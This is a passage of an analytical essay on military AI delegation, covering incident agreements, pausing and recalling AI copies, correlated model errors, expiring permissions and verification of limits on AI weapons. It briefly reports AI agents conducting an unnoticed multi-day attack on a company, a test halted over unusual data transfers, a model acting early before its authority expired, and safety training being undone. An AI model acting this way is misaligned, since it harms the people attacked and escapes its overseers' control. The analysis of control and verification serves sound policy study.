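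### An agreement on autonomous incidents

Governments that will not limit advance authority might still agree on what to do when it goes wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. The two navies promised to avoid dangerous manoeuvres near each other, signal their intentions and give notice of hazardous exercises, and their officers met every year to review incidents. Horowitz thinks the 1972 agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly".

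His version would create a forum where states could share information about AI-enabled autonomous systems, especially deployed ones, and notify one another of accidents. It could build on existing talks between the United States and China about maritime incidents. In the patrol boat case, the rival might have known in advance that uncrewed armed boats were operating in the area. After the sinking, the navy would have had a known contact to call and a familiar way to explain what had happened.

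The rival could not check the navy's explanation. In 1972 each captain could see the other ship turn towards him, and both crews could keep photographs and radar records. But as Horowitz acknowledges, nobody can directly observe how much autonomy a system has, and it is hard to show that an incident involving software was an accident. The navy would hold the only full logs and could alter them before handing them over. The rival could not use the agreement to establish what the trigger condition was, whether the boat was in automatic mode or whether a person had ordered the attack.

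A government that attacked on purpose would also have good reason to blame the software. If half of the sinkings in a tense period were deliberate and every government responsible claimed an accident, the claim would be true 50 per cent of the time. If making the claim meant suspending that type of boat for a month, some guilty governments would not make it. If only half of them did, while governments responsible for real accidents always did, the claim would be true 67 per cent of the time. An agreement that required such a suspension would therefore give the victim better evidence than one that only provided a telephone line, though perhaps not enough to stop the victim from retaliating.

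Horowitz expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime. Sharing too much could reveal a system's weaknesses or help a rival improve its own systems, and both worries grow as war approaches. He would prefer to share technology that improves safety without improving performance, as coded locks did for nuclear weapons, but admits it is unclear how this would work for AI. The proposal is easier to negotiate because no state would have to give up a weapon or reveal its code, but it would also leave every government free to delegate as much as it liked. Notice of an accident would also have to arrive before the other side's automated systems responded.

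## How AI systems compare with dual-capable forces

Current rules leave governments largely free to choose who or what holds standing authority. The table compares an AI system with a dual-capable missile unit and with a human commander who has standing authority.

| | Dual-capable missile unit | Human commander | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | An enemy can destroy the launchers if it finds them | An enemy can kill the commander or cut the link to superiors | Copies can survive elsewhere, but the weapons, sensors and computers they need may not |
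| Ambiguity of purpose | The missile may be nuclear or conventional | Secret orders may permit more than a rival expects | The same model may advise, defend or attack |
| Visibility to a rival | Satellites may see launchers or warhead convoys move | A rival may see the forces, but not the orders | A rival may see the computing site, but not the permissions |
| Recall | Possible only before launch | Possible while the link works, and the commander may have second thoughts | Possible if the stop reaches every copy, but not for missiles already fired |
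| Cost of acting on a larger scale | Another missile for every target | More people have to obey | Almost nothing for another copy, but each still needs a weapon or a way into a network |
| Independence of errors | Crews judge separately but share warning data | Commanders differ in temperament but share intelligence and doctrine | Copies given the same data tend to make the same mistake |

An AI system's main advantages are that its owner can pause it and copy it, but both are less useful in a crisis than they seem in peacetime.

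### Permissions that a rival cannot see

A navy that uses an AI model to advise officers about incoming missiles could let it fire interceptors by itself one day and strike launchers on the enemy's coast the next. Only the model's permissions would change, so the ships and computers would look the same. A rival that knew every detail of the hardware would still not know whether the model was authorized to advise, defend or attack.

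An AI system whose authority to act can be switched on or off creates an ambiguity like that of China's DF-26 missile, which can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead. But switching a missile unit to a nuclear mission takes warheads, trucks and specialists, which a rival may see. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that China is preparing nuclear missiles. It expects to spot a warhead convoy 80 per cent of the time if China is preparing them and 10 per cent of the time if it is not. Spotting one raises the estimate to about 30 per cent, and spotting none lowers it to about 1 per cent. Changing an AI system's permissions produces no convoy, so if the rival starts out thinking there is a 5 per cent chance that a navy has authorised its system to act, its estimate stays at 5 per cent whatever the navy does. The navy avoids the alarm that visible preparations cause, but it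 also loses a way to show that it is holding back.

The ambiguity is physically limited because a model can attack only with the weapons its owner has connected to it. If the ships carry only short-range interceptors, changing the model's permissions will not let it hit a launcher 300 kilometres inland. A government that wants to reassure a rival could therefore avoid connecting its defensive software to long-range weapons, though it would then have to run two systems instead of one.

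Shared computers also create entanglement between conventional and nuclear operations. If one data centre handles both fuel deliveries and nuclear warning, an attack meant to delay the fuel may look like an attempt to blind the nuclear forces. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that the escalatory effect of striking a rival's AI infrastructure will depend on how integral the AI is to the rival's military. The attacker may not know how integral it is, and an update could change that.

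Some weapons could combine both kinds of ambiguity. Horowitz and colleagues consider uncrewed aircraft that carry nuclear weapons, which a government might want for signalling or to make its retaliation more secure. They warn that someone could hack such an aircraft or that its operators could lose control of it. A rival watching one take off would have to guess both what it was carrying and what its software was allowed to do.

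### Four tests of a pause

The value of pausing an AI system depends on whether the stop command reaches every copy in time, what the pause leaves undefended, and whether a rival can verify or cause the pause.

Reaching every copy of an AI system takes longer than sending a signal. An article in Eurasia Review divides the response into detecting the problem, deciding what to do, delivering the order and confirming that it worked. If these steps take 20, 60, 10 and 30 seconds, a system that acts every 15 seconds can act six times before the order arrives and eight times before anyone knows that it has stopped. The article warns against quoting an average response time, because the average can hide an occasional delay long enough to allow a disaster.

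Detection can take by far the longest. In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents that had been in contact with one another took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not notice it until well after it had been contained, as Satter, Seetharaman and Cai reported in *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

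Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute stopped one of its own tests within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers, according to Eurasia Review. That is quick for a research laboratory, but a missile battery could fire every missile in its launchers in that time.

Knight Capital's staff had to find and stop each faulty server, but a system can be designed to stop by default. Each copy would need a fresh signal from headquarters every minute and would halt if none came. To stop every copy, the commander would only have to stop sending the signal, and even a copy that nobody remembered would halt within a minute. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft by Bucci, Caballero and Karp from a group that develops digital identity standards, similarly recommends that a system check whether its authority is still valid at the moment it acts, and normally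 refuse if it cannot complete the check. The draft acknowledges that no design removes the race between an action and its revocation, since the action may already be under way when the revocation is sent.

How much pausing an AI system weakens a missile defence depends on how well people can take over. Suppose the system stops 90 per cent of incoming missiles and a crew working by hand stops 50 per cent. In a raid of 20 missiles, a pause would let ten through instead of two. On a day with no raid, it would do no harm. A commander will therefore find it easy to pause the system in an exercise but very hard under attack, when a mistake would be most likely to widen the war.

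Two measures reduce this drawback. Eurasia Review recommends that operators practise essential tasks without the AI so they do not come to depend on it. A government can also pause one function at a time, for instance by stopping all strikes on territory while interceptors keep firing at missiles. This works only if the navy separated the two functions in the software before the crisis.

A rival would find it harder to verify that an AI system has been paused than to watch bombers return to base. A navy could show foreign inspectors a halted system on one ship while another copy ran elsewhere. Patell and Guest (2026) explain in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a rival would need to know both that the AI systems it can see are harmless and that there are no dangerous ones it cannot see. Checking for hidden systems might require tracking much of a country's computing power.

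Even a genuine pause reveals little about what the navy will do next, because the navy can end it in seconds. Patell and Guest, who study how a country with a decisive lead in AI could reassure its rivals, argue that a reassuring gesture is convincing only if an aggressive government would be less willing to make it than a peaceful one. A navy planning a surprise attack would gladly accept an hour's pause to make its rival relax. A peaceful government may also change its mind, or lose power, after the pause begins. A pause would be more convincing if it took a day to reverse, for example because crews had unloaded the missiles, but it would then leave the navy exposed for a day.

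The rival may also be able to cause the pause. If each copy halts when it receives no signal, the rival can disable them all by jamming the signal. If the system halts when its data become unreliable, the rival can corrupt the data. Horowitz and colleagues noted in 2019 that carefully designed false inputs could cause the neural networks then in wide use to misidentify them with high confidence, and that no complete remedy was known. A rival could use such inputs to trigger a safety halt as well as a false alarm.

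If a rival can cause a pause, pausing recreates the use-or-lose pressure it was meant to relieve. With C and D equal, the threshold for acting falls from 0.91 to 0.56 if the rival can disable four-fifths of the capability at the start of an attack instead of a tenth. Requiring pause orders to be coded would keep the rival from forging them, but the rival could still cause a pause by jamming communications if silence also triggered one. If silence did not trigger a pause, the copies would keep acting when nobody could reach them. A reasonable compromise is for silence to end permission to attack but not permission to intercept missiles, since a wrongly fired interceptor usually does less harm than a wrongly fired strike.

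### When an easy pause leads to more delegation

A reliable pause makes any one grant of authority safer, but leaders who know this may grant more authority. Suppose a pause prevents 80 per cent of the harm that mistakes would otherwise cause. If leaders delegate the same tasks as before, they face a fifth of the harm. If they delegate five times as much, the harm is the same as it was without the pause, and if they delegate more than that, it is greater.

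The larger danger is that leaders will judge the pause by how it performs in peacetime. A government that delegates four times as much because it expects the pause to prevent 80 per cent of the harm would anticipate 20 per cent less harm than with neither the pause nor the extra delegation. If jamming and confusion mean that the pause prevents only half the harm in a real crisis, the government faces twice as much harm as it would have with neither.

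Being able to pause a system easily could plausibly tempt leaders to delegate more to it, since Golden Dome's adjustable automation is attractive partly because operators can turn it down again. No study has measured how much more they would delegate. But some delegation is useful, and a government that refused ever to pause its systems would hardly be safer.

Being able to pause an AI system easily helps most when the harm builds up slowly and people can undo it. If a system wrongly sends 30 patrol boats towards a disputed island, the navy may have two hours to turn them round. A pause does little if the system's first mistake is a missile strike, because the damage will be done before anyone orders it to stop. The ease of pausing a system that sends out patrol boats therefore doesn't justify delegating missile strikes to one.

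### What copying protects

An AI system can continue from a backup, unlike a commander who is killed. This raises w, so its owner has less reason to act before an attack arrives. Suppose each computing site independently has a 70 per cent chance of being lost while the government waits. A system at one site has a 30 per cent chance of surviving. Keeping copies at five sites raises the chance that at least one survives to 83 per cent. If software were the only thing at risk and C and D were equal, the threshold for acting early would rise from 0.59 to 0.86.

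But a surviving copy of the software is useful only if some launchers survive too. If only 40 per cent of the launchers would survive the wait, keeping copies at five sites instead of one raises w from 0.12 to 0.33 and the threshold from 0.53 to 0.60. Even perfectly safe backups would raise the threshold only to 0.63. The government would gain more by hiding its launchers better than by adding a sixth copy.

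Sensors have the same weakness, because a copy of an AI system without radar data cannot tell whether its trigger condition has been met. AI systems also depend on physical computing sites. Some military software runs on a computer in a van, but the largest AI models need specialised chips, power and cooling, and a government may have few sites where it can run them. In cyber operations, the asset at risk is access to the other side's network. If fifty copies rely on the same software flaw, they will all lose access when the network's owner fixes that flaw.

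Backups also make it harder to know which copy is in charge. If a backup takes over when it loses contact with the main system, an enemy can cut the link between them and leave both copies active. Each might then fire at the same target, or one might attack while the other held fire under a ceasefire. Engineers can prevent this by requiring a majority of sites to agree before any copy acts, but an attack that destroys most of the sites would then leave the remaining copies unable to act. A government that fears losing its ability to retaliate will be tempted to drop the requirement.

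### One false trigger and 1,000 units

Suppose 1,000 armed units each have a 0.1 per cent chance of acting on a false trigger during a crisis. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63 per cent. If the units are identical and receive the same data, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that all 1,000 act and a 99.9 per cent chance that none does. The expected number of units that act is one in both cases.

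The table also includes an intermediate case where the units run ten different versions of the software that fail independently. The last column assumes that harm grows with the square of the number of units that act, so ten units do 100 times as much harm as one. This assumption is a crude way to account for the difference between an incident and a war.

| Errors | Chance that any unit acts | Average number acting when any do | Expected number | Expected harm |
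|---|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 63% | 1.6 | 1 | 2 |
| Ten versions of 100 units | 1% | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| All identical | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

Independent errors would cause frequent incidents, but a government could often apologise for one stray shot and correct the fault. Identical errors would give less warning, because after 100 crises there would still be a 90 per cent chance that nothing had gone wrong. Officials could take that clean record as proof of safety. An opponent would also find it hard to believe that 1,000 simultaneous attacks were an accident.

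Real AI systems fall somewhere between these extremes. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed formally that errors become perfectly correlated when several institutions use the same model. But 1,000 drones running the same model would not see exactly the same thing, and some language models give different answers to the same question. Human errors are not independent either. Commanders who read the same false intelligence report may all prepare for the same imaginary attack, though some may doubt the report.

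Buying models from different companies may not work well as a way to avoid shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a separate set of 349 models, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often, but the more accurate models also had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. A military that buys the best model from each of three suppliers may therefore get less diversity than it expects.

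The 60 per cent figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it cannot show how often a second model would repeat a false alarm. The questions came from a general knowledge test, not radar data. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) adds that models may agree on wrong answers partly because some questions are hard, even if the models do not depend on one another.

The remedy depends on why the models make the same error. If two models share a fault from similar training, a differently trained model might catch it. If the event itself is misleading, such as a space launch that looks like a missile, a third model would probably misread it too, and the money would be better spent on another kind of sensor. In both cases, the models would raise false alarms together, so their agreement would be weak confirmation, as it was between the two Patriot batteries near Karbala.

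### Scope, expiry, renewal and stages

Narrowing the scope of an authority is the best protection against correlated error because it limits what all the copies can do together. If 1,000 units may fire only at missiles in flight, a shared fault could waste 1,000 interceptors and bring down aircraft, but it could not destroy a rival's command posts. However, the system will do nothing in some situations where its owner would want it to act, and an enemy who learns the limits can stay just outside them.

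In a draft paper, Bucci and colleagues also warn that a system with several narrow permissions may combine them to do more than any one of them was meant to allow. A patrol boat, for example, might have permission to approach unidentified vessels and separate permission to fire on any vessel within three kilometres. It could then approach a vessel until it was close enough to fire on. Bucci and colleagues recommend that a system delegating work to another program should never pass on more authority than it holds. But they argue against banning delegation entirely, because a ban encourages people to share passwords and gives programs more access than they need.

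An expiry date keeps a forgotten permission from outlasting the crisis that justified it. Bucci and colleagues treat it as a practical safeguard that doesn't replace withdrawing authority as soon as the reason for it is gone. But authority may lapse in the middle of an attack, and a known deadline may make a system act early, as GPT-5.2 did in Payne's games.

Hiding the expiry date from the system could weaken the deadline effect. Suppose C and D are equal and the system treats losing its authority as losing the whole capability. In the last hour before a known expiry, w is zero and the threshold falls to 0.50. If the authority instead had a 1 per cent chance of ending in any given hour, w for an hour's wait would be 0.99 and the threshold would stay at 0.99. But the defence might then switch off without notice, so commanders would find it hard to plan around and a person would have to be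 ready to take over at any time. Nobody has tested whether this would work with current models.

Renewal makes officials reassess the situation before the authority continues. Eurasia Review argues that once the evidence behind an approval expires, officials should renew the authority on current evidence. Renewal takes time and attention. If 200 systems needed daily renewal and each renewal took two minutes, one officer would spend almost seven hours a day on them. Bucci and colleagues observe that people who face too many requests tend to grant broad authority to stop the interruptions. To keep the workload manageable, officials could review the most dangerous permissions daily and the rest monthly.

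Renewal also conflicts with one of the main reasons for delegating. Bucci and colleagues want systems to check whether the person behind a grant of authority can still authorise, redirect or revoke it. For an AI system that orders shipments, a missing owner is a good reason to stop. But a government may have given a retaliatory system its authority in case an attack killed the leadership. If that system needs daily renewal from the leaders, an enemy can disable it by killing them and waiting a day, so the same system cannot have both strict renewal and assured retaliation without its leaders.

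Staged permissions let a system do more only as the evidence becomes stronger. It might track a launcher on its own, need confirmation from a second sensor before jamming the launcher's communications, and need a person's approval to destroy it. Eurasia Review also proposes that a system lose permission to take actions that depend on an important input if it can no longer establish that the input is reliable. The system could then keep watching but not fire.

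The main drawback of stages is delay. Three approvals of four minutes each take 12 minutes, which is longer than some short-range missiles take to reach their targets. Commanders who expect to lose contact will also want to grant the next stage early. A government could avoid some of that pressure by permanently leaving the last stage with a person, but an enemy might then prevent the final order by cutting the link.

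### Checking limits on software

These limits reassure a rival only if the rival can check them. According to Lawfare, the difficulty of verifying how countries use autonomous systems is a major obstacle to restricting them. Governments do sign unverified agreements. Uppsala University (2026) reports that nearly 40 per cent of arms control agreements have no oversight. It also finds that independent verification expanded from the 1970s to the 1990s but has been in decline for thirty years.

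*AI Verification* (2021), a study by Matthew Mittelsteadt of Georgetown University, borrows a standard from Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense, under which inspectors need to detect a militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond and deny the violator any benefit. A ban on letting software attack without approval would struggle to meet this standard. A navy could obey the ban for ten years and change the software's permissions a minute before attacking, so even an inspector on board who noticed immediately would give the rival only a minute's warning.

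Most technical research concentrates on large data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on AI. One uses security features inside AI chips. Two use outside devices, one to record the data passing between chips and the other to record measurements such as the chips' power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The paper concludes that states could eventually become confident in such checks, but that until research makes substantial progress, a determined state could probably get round the methods based on chips and devices.

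These methods would be more useful for limiting the development of powerful models than for limiting a weapon's permissions. Baker and colleagues consider only activities that use thousands of chips for several months, while a missile battery's software may run on a single computer. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that military AI needs checks by several parties because current AI commitments rely on self-verification, and it recommends computing power as a quantity that inspectors can measure. But a model uses about the same computing power whether its owner lets it recommend a strike or carry one out.

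Checking the model would not be enough either. A developer can train a model to refuse certain orders, but Patell and Guest note that anyone who holds its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply undo some of the usual training methods. A rival would need to know both that the model had once refused to attack and that nobody had altered it since. Hardware that enforces such limits might take several years to develop.

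Staff are a more immediate source of evidence. An officer could reveal that the navy's secret instructions let its software attack, as historians and former officials revealed Eisenhower's instructions. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, although their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Whistleblowers could expose a standing policy in peacetime but would be much less likely to expose a change made an hour before an attack.

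Physical limits come closer to meeting Nitze's standard. Inspectors could check that a launcher has no data connection to the AI system, or that a person has to turn a key before it will fire. A government could reverse these limits, but rewiring 200 launchers would take longer and involve more people than editing a file. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns against autonomous weapons, argues that verifying narrow exceptions to a ban would not be particularly difficult if the exceptions were clearly defined (ICRAC 2018). This argument is more convincing for weapons whose hardware limits them to defence, such as a short-range gun fixed to a ship, than for a missile that can hit either an aircraft or a building.

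Another approach is to establish afterwards whether a person ordered an attack. In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) proposes secure records for armed uncrewed vehicles. In the earlier example of a patrol boat that sinks a rescue craft, the boat would record its sensor data, any command from an operator and the time. A program would compute a short code from the record, and an altered record would no longer match that code. The navy would deposit the code with an international body the same day and keep the record secret. If the rival disputed the navy's account, the navy could release the record and the body could check it against the code.

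This would stop the navy from rewriting its logs after learning what the rival suspected. If the record included the rule the software had applied, it could also show the trigger condition. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann would add routine inspections of the places where countries develop, test and store such weapons. They expect national intelligence to reveal any violation large enough to threaten another country's security.

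But the code proves only that the record has not changed since the navy deposited it. A navy that planned to cheat could program the boat to add a false operator command to the record as it fired. Even a true record would not show whether the operator had thought about the command for ten minutes or pressed a button as soon as the screen lit up. The rival would also receive the evidence days after the sinking, when it might already have retaliated.
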